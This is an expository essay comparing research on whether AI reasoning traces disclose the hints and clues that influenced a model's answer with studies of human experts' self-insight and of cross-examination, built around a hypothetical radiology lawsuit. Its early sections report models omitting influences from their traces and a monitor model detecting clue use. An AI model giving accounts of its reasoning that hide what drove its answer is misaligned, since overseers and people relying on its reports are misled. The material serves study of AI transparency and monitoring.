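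Jia and colleagues use a separate model to judge sufficiency. To estimate the other two properties, they block the part of the network that produces the answer from drawing directly on the prompt or on the trace, or they calculate how sensitive the answer is to each. They checked the measures on two models whose traces disclosed hints 89.4% and 54.3% of the time. Some measures ranked the models in the expected order, but one measure of necessity reversed it. This check also brings back the problem of who judges whether a trace discloses a hint, though Jia and colleagues used four judging models instead of one.

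A trace with all three properties could still describe the wrong method, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59. The model described carrying the one, but one path through its network had estimated the sum and another had computed the last digit.

The model gave that account after answering, but suppose it had written "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the one" in its trace beforehand. That text could have determined the answer even if the network had computed each of those numbers by estimating and matching digits. The schoolbook method is a good justification for the answer, and no hint test would have found the mismatch between that method and the network's computation, because nobody had planted a hint. Lindsey and colleagues found it by examining the network's internal activity.

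Other researchers are trying to make such examination routine. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a detector on internal signals to tell faithful traces from unfaithful ones. It achieved an average balanced accuracy of about 0.75 on one model (guessing would score 0.5). This is useful progress, but the detector still makes too many errors to settle what happened in a single disputed report, and it needs access to the model's internals.

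### When the model needs its trace

METR argues that hint tests understate how well traces reflect a model's reasoning because their hints are so simple. A model can use "the professor thinks it's A" without writing anything down, so the remark need not appear in the trace. If using a clue takes several steps of reasoning, the model will probably have to write some of them out. Anthropic had raised the same possibility, noting that its questions were not hard enough to make the trace necessary.

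To test this, METR used difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that the model failed in all ten attempts without a clue. The researchers then supplied one of 131 clues. Some gave the answer outright, while others disguised it. One disguised clue was a record of a software change that listed the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers also measured how well the model could decode each clue without a trace, to find which clues required reasoning.

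The researchers collected 21,272 traces in which the model used a clue that it could not decode without reasoning. Only three traces plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue, and the researchers were unsure whether the model had used the clue in those three. This is strong evidence that models usually write out the reasoning they need to reach an answer.

METR's result is weaker evidence that models' traces show where the reasoning came from. METR counted a trace as faithful if the model either showed every major step or acknowledged the clue. A model could therefore show the full calculation, say it came from a dream, and still pass. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, models did not reliably do so, even when the clue was difficult. Similarly, an expert witness who copied a colleague's calculation and told the jury it came to her in a dream would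 have shown her working but given a false source.

An investigator might still catch her, and METR found that another model could catch the models. It gave OpenAI's o3 the mathematics problem and the trace, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had solved the problem honestly. OpenAI's o3 caught 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. It did almost as well on clues that needed no reasoning, because a trace that jumps to the answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious.

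The usefulness of such a detector would depend on how common the problem is. Suppose that 10 of a hospital's 1,000 reports rely on an improper clue. At METR's error rates, the detector would flag nearly all 10, along with about 38 reports that don't rely on one. An auditor could reasonably review all the flagged reports, but a flag alone would be poor evidence that a particular report relied on an improper clue.

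The 21,272 traces are also less varied than readers might expect from a set that large, because many of the clues came from the same templates. The researchers had to write unusual prompts to make the models use the clues reliably, and METR cautions against generalising too far.

More importantly for the lawsuit, METR expects traces to be much less informative about simple influences, such as a job applicant's protected characteristics. A patient's insurance status, a hospital label and a file name are also simple, because they can sway the system without a chain of reasoning. The argument that traces are informative would apply better to a report that compared measurements of the nodule across several earlier films, since the model might have to write those measurements down to use them.

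### What an omission can mean

A trace that leaves out an influence may still be accurate in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any readable account of a large computation must omit something, and that hint tests treat an omission as if it made the whole account false. In their main experiments, on three small models, when a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint. But other tests, such as replacing the trace with dots, showed that many of those traces had affected the answer.

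They also generated 128 traces for each question to see whether any would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 traces, while the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference when the hint was a line of data or a visual mark. So for some hints, whether a particular trace mentions them partly depends on chance. Running the system repeatedly can therefore help an auditor, but a juror has only one report.

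*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* notes that open-source reasoning models often begin by summarising the question, and tend to mention the hint at that point. It argues that on short problems the models may have no reason to mention the hint again, because it is still in their input and they are unlikely to lose track of it.

Zaman and Srivastava separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning trace. They found that even when the trace never mentioned the hint, some of the hint's influence came from changing the reasoning, which then changed the answer.

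The radiologist's testimony may have had the same flaw. The irregular edge may have contributed to her opinion, but she left out the lawyer's remark that led her to see it.

A trace like this could satisfy Jia and colleagues' condition for completeness. If the file name affects the answer only by causing the model to write "irregular edge", someone who has read those words can predict the answer just as well without the file name. The trace would still fail the hint test, which is more useful to a juror here because he wants to know whether the report of an irregular edge is evidence that the edge was irregular.

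A model that leaves out a hint is not necessarily lying. Lying means saying something one believes to be false, usually to deceive, and the omission does not establish that the model has such a belief or aim. The argument for fish as a cause of cancer is worse than an omission because it gives bad reasons for a wrong answer, but a disclosure rate counts it the same as a sound argument that leaves out the professor.

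A disclosure rate covers only the cases in which a hint changed the answer, so a rate of 25% does not mean that 75% of a model's traces are unfaithful. Models also differ in how often hints change their answers. In Young's test of 12 models, R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 had similar disclosure rates, 74.8% and 73.1%. But on the same questions, R1 followed the written hints 1,193 times and MiniMax only 554 times, so R1 gave about 300 answers with an undisclosed influence and MiniMax about 150. A hospital choosing between them would have good reason to prefer MiniMax on this point, although its disclosure rate is slightly lower.

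A good score is just as limited, since it applies only to the hints the researchers planted. Qwen3.5-27B's traces disclosed 96.4% of the hints about how an automated grader would mark the question, but only 24.2% of those that cited a professor. The tester in the lawsuit would have to rename the files to find out how often a trace mentions a file name, because neither figure measures that.

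## Do experts' stated reasons match what drove the judgment?

Psychologists tested whether people report what influences their choices long before anyone tested models by planting hints in prompts. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made famous in 1977, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but they explained their choice by the stockings' quality, and nobody gave position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their own behaviour as an onlooker would, by applying common-sense theories about causes.

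Choice-blindness experiments, in which people defend a choice they never made after their real choice is secretly swapped, seem to support this. In the original study of faces, participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the choices of 50 people who were picking the better of two chatbot replies, and they noticed 9% of the swaps. One participant chose a reply about Venus and, after the swap, praised the accuracy of a reply that called Lucifer a planet.

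These were laypeople with little at stake. A radiologist has trained for years to describe what she sees, so her reasons might be more faithful. Much of the evidence about professionals comes from policy capturing, in which researchers infer from a person's many decisions which facts the person weighs, then compare the result with what the person says.

### Inferring what a doctor weighs

A policy-capturing study usually has four steps:

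1. Researchers write a set of cases described by the same few facts, called cues, and vary each cue independently of the others.
2. The professional judges every case.
3. The researchers fit an equation that predicts her judgments from the cues. The coefficients are her inferred weights.
4. She states how much weight she gave each cue, and the researchers compare the two sets of weights.

Suppose that the radiologist in the lawsuit reads eight written descriptions of a nodule and rates from 0 to 100 how strongly she would recommend a CT scan. The descriptions cover every combination of three facts: whether the edge is irregular or smooth, whether the nodule measures 14 or 8 millimetres, and whether a patient's lawyer or a hospital asked for her opinion. In this invented example, her ratings fit the equation:

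Rating = 10 + 10*E* + 40*S* + 30*L*

*E* is 1 if the edge is irregular, *S* is 1 if the nodule is the larger size, and *L* is 1 if the lawyer asked. Otherwise, each is 0. A small, smooth nodule from a hospital gets a rating of 10, and a large, irregular one from a lawyer gets 90. The researchers then ask her to divide 100 points among the three facts by how much each influenced her.

| Fact | Points she assigns | Effect on her rating | Share of total effect |
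|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular edge | 60 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Larger size | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Lawyer asked | 0 | 30 | 37.5% |

Researchers often summarise the match between stated and inferred weights as a correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated. Her correlation is −0.5, mainly because she gives the most points to the edge, which mattered least.

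Real doctors are less consistent than this, so researchers use more cases and choose the coefficients that minimize the squared prediction errors. The equation describes the pattern in a doctor's judgments, but she may not have reached them by adding up weighted factors.

Doctors judging written cases also don't see the patient. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) describes a check on whether this affects their judgments. Rheumatologists judged how severe their patients' disease was and, some weeks later, judged written versions of the same cases. The typical correlation between the two sets of judgments was 0.9.

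### What family doctors said and did

*General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) studied 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England. Each doctor read 130 imaginary cases with 13 cues, such as age, smoking and diabetes, and said how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Afterwards they rated each cue's influence from 0 to 10.

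Of the 34 doctors interviewed, 31 said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe, but it had a statistically significant effect on the judgments of only 7 of the 33 doctors with usable data. A test of this size could have missed a small effect, but the doctors' ratings were also out of proportion to the inferred weights. The median rating was 7 for family history and 9 for cholesterol level, while the average weights were 0.06 and 0.38.

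Doctors were generally right when they said they had not used a cue, but when they said they had used one, they might or might not have. They also admitted to some unflattering reasons. Nineteen said they were less likely to treat smokers, and a common comment was "why help someone who is unwilling to help themselves?"

In her doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), Harries found that only about four of the 12 or 13 available cues influenced the average doctor, across several kinds of decision. Kirwan and colleagues found that equations fitted to rheumatologists' earlier judgments accounted for 88% of the variation in their judgments of new patients. The doctors' own descriptions of how they judged accounted for 34%, even though they gave these descriptions after finishing the task.

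Such gaps can hide disagreements between experts. Two rheumatologists who cared for the same patients gave similar accounts of how they assessed the disease, but their judgments of 50 written cases showed that one relied heavily on the patient's overall assessment and the other ignored it. In another example from Kirwan and colleagues, two doctors described rules for diagnosing ear infections that implied they would agree in 80% of cases, but the rules inferred from their decisions implied agreement in 58%.

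Discussion alone may not bring experts' judgments much closer together. Two clinicians who were choosing patients for a trial discussed their decisions in detail for an hour, and the correlation between their judgments rose only from 0.63 to 0.64. After another hour of discussion, with charts of their inferred weights, it rose to 0.76. This is just one pair, but it suggests that jurors who hear two experts give the same reasons should not assume the experts would judge the next film alike.

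Perhaps doctors know their own policies but struggle to put them into numbers. Harries, Evans and Dennis tested this in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) by asking 32 family doctors to pick out their own policies from sets that included their colleagues'. Newell and Shanks describe the procedure in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). Ten months after judging the 130 cases, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of inferred weights, including their own, and chose the three that seemed closest to how they prescribed. They then did the same with 12 charts of stated weights.

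By guessing, a doctor would include the right chart 25% of the time. The doctors managed it 48% of the time for their inferred weights and 50% for their stated ones. If some doctors recognised their inferred policy and the rest guessed, the share *k* who recognised it would be:

*k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.25 = 0.48, so *k* ≈ 0.31

The doctors therefore had some insight into how they prescribed, but under this simple model about seven in ten were guessing. They recognised what they had said about themselves hardly better than they recognised what the researchers had inferred about them.

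In a second study, 30 doctors chose which facts about each patient to look at. The facts they looked at most tended to match the ones they had rated as influential, but not the ones that affected their decisions. Doctors may therefore know which facts they pay attention to and mistake these for the facts that sway them. For example, a doctor who always checks the family history will remember doing so, even if it rarely changes what she prescribes.

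Rule 26 requires the radiologist to disclose in her report the facts she considered as well as the basis and reasons for her opinion. If she resembles these doctors, she is probably more reliable about what she considered than about what decided her opinion. She may well have looked closely at the nodule's edge, even if it did not decide her opinion.

### Magistrates and bail

English magistrates decide whether a defendant should be free or in custody until the next hearing. Many are part-time volunteers and less specialised than a radiologist, but the law sets out what they should consider. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), the psychologist Mandeep Dhami compared two models for predicting magistrates' decisions in two London courts. The due process model combined all the relevant information about a case. The other model was a simple rule that relied on what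 the police, the prosecution and the previous bench of magistrates had already decided or requested.

The simple rule predicted the decisions better in both courts. Dhami described the magistrates as "passing the buck", and found that the earlier decisions they relied on were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases. A bench that followed the prosecution could still have cited the offence or the defendant's record as its reason.

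Better prediction does not prove that the magistrates copied anyone, because they and the prosecutors may have responded to something about the defendant that the researcher did not record. Hypothetical cases avoid this problem, because the researcher controls everything the magistrates know. Dhami's earlier thesis, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (2001), used both real and hypothetical cases and again found that a simple rule predicted decisions best. Under this rule, a single cue settles the decision, whatever else the case contains. For some magistrates, the law on bail did not tell them to use that cue, but magistrates did not report such cues as influential. Of the findings about professionals, this is the closest to a reasoning trace that leaves out a hint.

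Dhami also tested whether magistrates would decide the same case the same way twice. The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic* reports that more than 80 magistrates from 44 courts read 27 hypothetical cases, plus copies of seven of them with only the name changed. More than two-thirds of the magistrates were inconsistent on at least one of the seven. Experience made no difference, and the magistrates were highly confident in their decisions.

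The result is less alarming than it sounds. If a magistrate had a 15% chance of deciding any one duplicate differently, the chance of at least one inconsistency in seven would be:

1 − 0.85⁷ ≈ 68%

When a magistrate refuses bail in one version of a case and grants it in another with the same facts, the reason given for refusing cannot be the whole explanation.

### The defence of introspection

Newell and Shanks argue that psychologists have accepted evidence of unconscious influence too readily. They propose that, to test fairly what people know about their decisions, researchers should ask about information that directly affected the decision, ask as soon as possible, give people good cues for remembering, and keep out distortions such as a wish to please the experimenter.

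By these standards, participants in the stockings experiment were asked the wrong question. They usually examined the stockings from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and preferred the newer pair unless it seemed worse, they would end up with the last pair. They would then be right to say that they chose on quality, even though position affected the result. Newell and Shanks compare this with someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

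Newell and Shanks distinguish the information that triggers a decision from the earlier events that put that information in someone's mind, and they think it unfair to accuse people of lacking insight because they overlook the earlier events. This defence is less useful to an expert witness. The radiologist may be right that the irregular edge triggered her opinion, but the jury also needs to know that the lawyer's remark led her to see one.

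Newell and Shanks also criticise policy capturing, the method used in a study that found a correlation of only 0.34 between 13 stockbrokers' stated and inferred weights. Experts in such studies often state their weights once, after a long series of judgments, and may think they are being asked how important a cue is in medicine or finance generally. Using cases in which the cues are uncorrelated can also mislead. A doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs may rely on one in some cases and the other in others. She will rate both as important, while the regression gives each a moderate weight.

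People's accounts of how they make judgments are sometimes more accurate when researchers use better methods to collect them. When flight instructors described their policies in structured interviews, the descriptions predicted the judgments of 12 of 19 instructors better than the inferred weights did. In laboratory tasks where people rated their reliance on each cue after every prediction, their ratings closely followed the inferred weights.

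The recognition test used with the family doctors came from Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty, whose participants were students. As Newell and Shanks recount, the students identified their own policies well above chance, and Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight". But in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992), as in their earlier study, stated and inferred weights matched only poorly to moderately. The inferred weights also predicted new judgments better than the stated weights in almost every case. People can apparently recognise a policy that they cannot describe well, but this is of limited use in court, where a witness has to describe it. Harries tested and rejected the explanation that the doctors' poor self-insight was an artefact of fitting a simple additive equation.

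*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for introspection. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described in a table of nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone. The average correlation between a person's stated weights and those inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. When the researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, their average prediction was 0.44.

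About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages for homes fell only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. To test Nisbett and Wilson's claim about onlookers, Morris and colleagues also showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for guessing the weights accurately. For homes, the participants' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the onlookers' guesses did, and for films, five times as much. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that an onlooker cannot work out. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their full method, compared with about 17% by chance.

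Morris and colleagues' participants were choosing for themselves, and they had not been taught how much a feature such as a kitchen should matter. Doctors have learned what should matter, and Harries found some support for the idea that their stated policies partly reflect that ideal. The researchers also showed participants every attribute in a table and told them to pay attention to how they chose. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of influences that nobody lists for them, and may be reluctant to notice or admit social biases. Their study did not test influences such as a lawyer's hint about where to look.

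Accuracy also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people's ratings of their own insight did not predict it. A juror would therefore be unwise to trust a witness more because she seems to understand what drove her judgment.

### Scores that cannot sit side by side

In studies of both people and models, researchers vary something and check whether the report reflects it. People noticed 13% of face swaps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed 25% of hints, but these figures don't show that the model is more honest. A face swap tests whether someone remembers a choice, while a hint test checks whether a model mentions an influence on its answer.

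Policy capturing is closer to a hint test, but the two record different errors. A model in a hint test has to mention the hint unprompted, while a doctor in a policy-capturing study rates every cue on a list. The family doctors' typical error was to say they had relied on cues that had little effect on their judgments, which a hint test never counts. A rating task would miss the influence of any cue left off the list, such as a file name.

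Suppose the radiologist in the invented example always mentions the nodule's size in her reports and never mentions who asked for her opinion. Her disclosure rate would be 100% in a hint test that varied the size and 0% in one that varied who asked. Her correlation would be −0.5 in both cases. None of these figures can be converted into the others.

The inferred weights can also be wrong. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that self-insight studies compare two reconstructions of a person's policy, one from statistics and one from what the person says. A poor match may therefore come from errors in either reconstruction.

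A few researchers have given models tests first used on people. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character had randomly generated weights for five attributes. The models saw examples of the characters' choices but never the weights. In a separate session, the models reported weights that had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights inferred from their choices. Versions without this training could not guess the weights, so common sense does not explain the result. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

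Plunkett and colleagues note that this is similar to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. But the model figure is one correlation across all the characters and attributes, whereas the human figure is an average of each person's own correlation. The people also remembered making their choices, while the models had no record of theirs. And the models were answering a direct question, so the result does not show that their traces would include the same information unprompted.

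Wu tested both people and models. In the model version, Wu calmly told each of 15 models that it had preferred the reply it had actually rejected. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time. People missed 91% of swaps, but they had to rely on memory because they could no longer see the reply they had chosen, while the models still had their original answers in their input. When the original answer was only a letter, with no reasons, DeepSeek's R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time instead of 1.5%, though six models still almost never did.

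### A test for radiologists and models

No one appears to have given professionals and models the same cases and scored their reasons by the same rule. A study that did so with chest films could work like this:

1. Radiologists and models read the same films, each with a short record. The researchers vary about six facts at random, including some that should matter, such as the patient's age, and some that should not, such as who asked for the reading.
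2. Each reader gives a verdict and written reasons, without knowing which facts the researchers will check.
3. The reader then rates how much each fact mattered, and predicts the verdict they would have given if one fact had been different.
4. Weeks later, the radiologists read the altered cases, mixed with unaltered repeats and new cases. The models process the same cases in fresh sessions.
5. Judges who do not know whether a person or a model wrote the reasons score them all by one rule.
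6. Other radiologists and models see the cases and verdicts, but not the reasons, and guess which facts mattered.

The limit of six facts is for the radiologists' benefit. *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement* (Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues, 2008), a review of 30 studies of clinicians' decisions, recommends no more than six to eight facts per case. The unaltered repeats show how many verdicts would have changed anyway, and the guesses show whether the radiologists know more about their own decisions than an outsider could infer.

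The prediction step borrows from *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), which asks models that take both images and text to name the answer they would give without one of these inputs. Researchers can then remove that input and check the prediction. The prompts originally told models that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this remark raised the median predicted rate of answer changes on one set of questions from 10.3% to 32.0%. In 52 of 64 comparisons using alternative wordings, models' answers changed more often than the models had predicted. Radiologists and models would therefore need to be asked the same questions, preferably in several wordings.

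The judges should separately record omitted influences, false claims of influence, and incorrect statements about the film. If they combined the first two, the family doctors' typical error would not show up in the results. Zaman and Srivastava do not treat every omission in a trace as unfaithful, and a radiologist could fairly ask for the same allowance.

Memory is harder to equalise because researchers can't erase a radiologist's memory of her earlier cases, though a delay and many other films in between would weaken it. They could test each model with and without its earlier reports in the input to find out how much the difference matters.

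The hardest part would be finding enough radiologists. Suppose 8% of verdicts change depending on who asked for the reading. A radiologist who reads 20 pairs of cases would change fewer than two verdicts on average, too few to calculate her own disclosure rate. Sixty radiologists would provide about 96 changed verdicts, enough to estimate the group's rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. The true margin would be wider because one reader's verdicts tend to resemble each other, a problem that 20 of the studies reviewed by Bachmann and colleagues did not correct for. Researchers could calculate a single model's rate by running it on thousands of pairs, but a jury hearing a radiologist testify would have only the average rate for her colleagues.

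## Does cross-examination expose mistaken experts?

Although jurors cannot run an experiment on the radiologist while she testifies, they can watch a hostile defence lawyer question her. The lawyer may ask leading questions, which suggest the answer.

He can suggest that she is biased: "You knew where the tumour had appeared before you opened the March film, didn't you?" He can confront her with an earlier statement: "Two years ago you told a jury that a careful reader could easily miss a nodule of this size. What has changed?" He can attack the data she used ("Did you ask for any of the patient's older films?"), her method ("Has anyone tested how often you see nodules that aren't there?") or how she applied it ("You say an edge has to be judged on an enlarged image. Did you enlarge this one?").

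He can also try to get her to agree with him. If he asks, "Good radiologists do sometimes miss nodules like this, don't they?", an honest witness will probably say yes, and the patient's own expert will have supported part of the defence's case.

Such questions work best when the lawyer can check the answer against a record, such as a film, a transcript or an invoice. He can prove that she knew about the tumour, but he has no record that would contradict her if she says that knowing about it didn't influence her. She will probably say so and may well believe it, like the forensic experts who did not recognise their own bias toward the side that hired them.

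John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Edmond, Cunliffe and colleagues (2019) quote this claim and dispute it in *Forensic Science Evidence and the Limits of Cross-Examination*. One way to test it is to examine trials now known to have convicted the wrong person.

### Experts at the trials of innocent people

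Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, sought the trial transcripts of 156 people who had faced forensic testimony and were later cleared by DNA testing. They obtained 137 in which the prosecution had called a forensic analyst. In 82 of these trials (60%), an analyst gave invalid testimony, meaning a conclusion that misstated the scientific data or had no data behind it. The 82 trials involved 72 analysts from 25 states, so a few rogue witnesses do not explain the result.

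A few questions might have exposed the analyst's error at Gary Dotson's 1979 rape trial. The analyst testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which only 11% of white people have. But the sample also contained fluids from the victim, who was type B too. Her blood markers could have hidden the man's, so he could have had any blood type.

The ratio used earlier for the radiologist's report shows how much difference this makes. It compares how likely the type B result was if Dotson left the semen with how likely it was if another man did:

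As the analyst presented it: 1/0.11 ≈ 9

Allowing for the victim's blood type: 1/1 = 1

A juror who started at even odds would become about 90% confident that the semen was Dotson's on the analyst's version of the evidence, but should stay at even odds on the correct version. A lawyer could have revealed this by asking what the victim's blood type was and whether it could account for the result, but the lawyer would have had to know why it mattered.

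Defence lawyers rarely cross-examined analysts about invalid testimony, and they called experts of their own in only 19 of the 137 trials. Having an expert did not always help. Gerald Davis's expert, who was paid $100, told the jury that the semen could not have come from Davis. The prosecution's analyst, Fred Zain, blamed bacteria for the test results that excluded Davis. The jury convicted Davis, and West Virginia's highest court upheld the verdict.

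These figures do not show how often cross-examination fails. The study included only defendants who had been convicted, so it leaves out any trial in which a lawyer discredited the analyst and won an acquittal. Most of the trials were rape cases from the 1980s, and other evidence, such as a victim's identification, usually supported the conviction too. Garrett and Neufeld had both represented some of the people in the study, and the students who checked their work could see how they had classified the testimony. However, Garrett and Neufeld put the transcripts online, so anyone who doubts a classification can read the testimony.

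Sometimes a lawyer cannot expose an error because the other side is hiding the evidence. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison* describes the trial of Gary Nelson, whom a Georgia jury sentenced to death for murdering a six-year-old girl. The director of a state crime laboratory testified that he had examined a hair from her body and could narrow its source to about 120 of the county's 60,000 Black residents, including Nelson. He had never examined the hair. The FBI had examined it and reported that it was unsuitable for significant comparison. Prosecutors withheld that report, and Nelson spent 11 years on death row.

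### The FBI's review of hair testimony

Hair comparison also provides evidence from trials whose defendants may have been guilty. An examiner compares features of two hairs, such as pigment and scales, side by side under a microscope. Nobody knows how common these features are, so an examiner can properly say at most that a hair could have come from the defendant. In 2013 the FBI and the Justice Department announced a review of cases in which FBI examiners might have claimed more than this. They worked with the Innocence Project, which Neufeld co-founded, and an association of defence lawyers.

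According to Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony in at least 90% of Microscopic Hair Analysis Cases* (2015), by 14 April 2015 reviewers had found erroneous statements in 257 (96%) of the 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony had helped the prosecution. Of 28 examiners, 26 had made errors in their testimony or reports. Errors also appeared in 33 of 35 cases that ended in a death sentence, and nine of those defendants had already been executed. A 2018 update cited by the Death Penalty Information Center put the rate at 93% of 484 cases.

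The errors in this review are exaggerations, which do not prove that the hair came from someone else or that the defendant was innocent. The counts also do not measure how often defence lawyers objected. But examiners gave this testimony under oath for decades, knowing that a lawyer could question them, and cross-examination did not stop the practice. DNA testing prompted the review by clearing three men who had been convicted partly on the evidence of three different FBI examiners.

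Even when an expert accurately concedes the limits of the evidence, jurors may still give it too much weight. The National Registry of Exonerations reported in December 2023 that hair comparison had contributed to the convictions of at least 129 people who were later cleared. The registry's director, Simon Cole, said that even carefully phrased testimony had helped to convict innocent people. He suspects that jurors assumed the evidence must be powerful because a scientist had come to court to present it.

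### Doubting an expert and spotting a mistake

A lawyer can make jurors doubt an expert without helping them work out whether she is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 experts testify and 20 are mistaken. If cross-examination makes jurors reject half of the experts regardless of who is right, they will reject 10 mistaken experts and 40 correct ones. Of the 50 they still believe, 10 are mistaken, the same 20% as before cross-examination. If it instead makes them reject 15 of the mistaken experts and 8 of the correct ones, only 5 of the 77 they still believe are mistaken, or about 6%.

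Psychologists call the first effect scepticism and the second sensitivity. To tell them apart, an experiment has to vary both the quality of the expert's evidence and the questioning, then check whether questioning widens the gap between jurors' opinions of good and bad evidence.

Kirshenbaum (2021), in *Persuasion Factors that Influence the Effectiveness of Cross-Examination of a Forensic Expert*, had 563 mock jurors read about a robbery in which a prosecution analyst said that fingerprints from the scene matched the defendant's. Only the questioning varied. The defence lawyer could attack the analyst's field, his trustworthiness, his consistency or the foundation for his opinion, and the 16 versions covered every combination of these attacks, including none. Jurors who thought worse of the analyst on these points generally found his testimony less credible, and those who found him less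 credible were less inclined to think the defendant guilty.

This is useful to a defence lawyer, who wants jurors to doubt the match whether or not it is correct. But the analyst gave the same account of the match in every version, so the experiment could not show whether the questions help jurors tell a sound match from a mistaken one.

### When questioning helped mock jurors

Experiments that do vary the evidence have had mixed results. In *Reasoning about scientific evidence* (Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert, 1999), university students acted as jurors in a lawsuit over a hostile workplace. In some versions, the expert relied on a study that measured what it was supposed to measure, and in others on one that did not. The students' opinion of the research depended on cues such as whether other scientists accepted it, but not on how good its measurements were. Cross-examination did not make them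 more sensitive to measurement quality.

Margaret Bull Kovera, who worked on many of these experiments, reviews them in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. The clearest success she reports for cross-examination comes from her 2015 experiment with Austin, in which scientifically informed questions helped jurors notice that a study had no control group. Without an untreated group for comparison, for example, researchers cannot tell whether a treatment made a difference.

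Chorn and Kovera (2019) found no such success with two other flaws. According to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?*, 192 mock jurors heard from a psychologist who had measured a student's intelligence. In one version, she used a test of only average reliability. In another, the test was good, but she had given it only to children school officials already thought might need remedial classes, so she knew what result to expect. In some versions, the lawyer asked her about these problems.

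The psychologist candidly told the jury how reliable the test was and, where relevant, admitted that her expectations could have made the result invalid. The admission was clearer than most lawyers could hope for, but the questions still did not help jurors judge the evidence. With 192 people spread over several versions, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The second flaw is also the radiologist's. If jurors respond as they did in this experiment, getting her to admit it may not help them much. Chorn and Kovera suggest that laypeople may be more familiar with control groups. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, cites a survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group.

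Judges may not filter out such evidence before cross-examination. Chorn and Kovera also gave a summary of the case to 111 judges and 95 lawyers. The quality of the testing did not affect whether the judges would admit the testimony or whether the lawyers would try to exclude it.

The most encouraging result comes from *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), in which 192 students deliberated in 32 juries of six. They listened to a recorded trial in which a worker blamed his colon cancer on industrial chemicals. Each side's expert relied on a rat study. One study was sound, while the other had no control group, exposed the rats to the chemicals in an unrealistic way and had not been peer reviewed. The researchers switched which side had the better study, so jurors could not do well just by favouring the worker or the company.

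In every version, lawyers questioned both experts about their qualifications, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half of the juries also heard the lawyer ask the weaker expert about the flaws in his study. After deliberating, jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6:

| Questions to the weaker expert | Stronger expert | Weaker expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees and credentials only | 4.76 | 4.36 | 0.40 |
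| Fees, credentials and flaws in the study | 5.07 | 3.52 | 1.55 |

The gap between the two experts' ratings was nearly four times as large when jurors had heard about the flaws, and the stronger expert did not lose credibility. This suggests that the jurors became better at telling strong testimony from weak, rather than more sceptical of experts in general. Most of the benefit appeared only after the jurors deliberated. Before deliberation, those who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost equally, at 4.52 and 4.45. Experiments that skip deliberation may therefore underestimate the effect of good questioning.

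The result has limits. One of the weaker study's flaws was a missing control group, the flaw jurors find easiest to grasp. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that fitted the better study, and the rest either chose the other verdict or ran out of time. When the lawyers asked only about fees and credentials, students who disliked effortful thinking seemed to become less accurate during deliberation, though the effect was not quite statistically significant.

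### Calling another expert

The defence can also call its own radiologist to say that the nodule's edge is smooth. In *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors about unreliable expert evidence*, Levett and Kovera tested the effect of opposing experts using a written criminal trial. They varied the quality of the defence expert's research, whether a prosecution expert replied, and whether that reply criticised the research methods.

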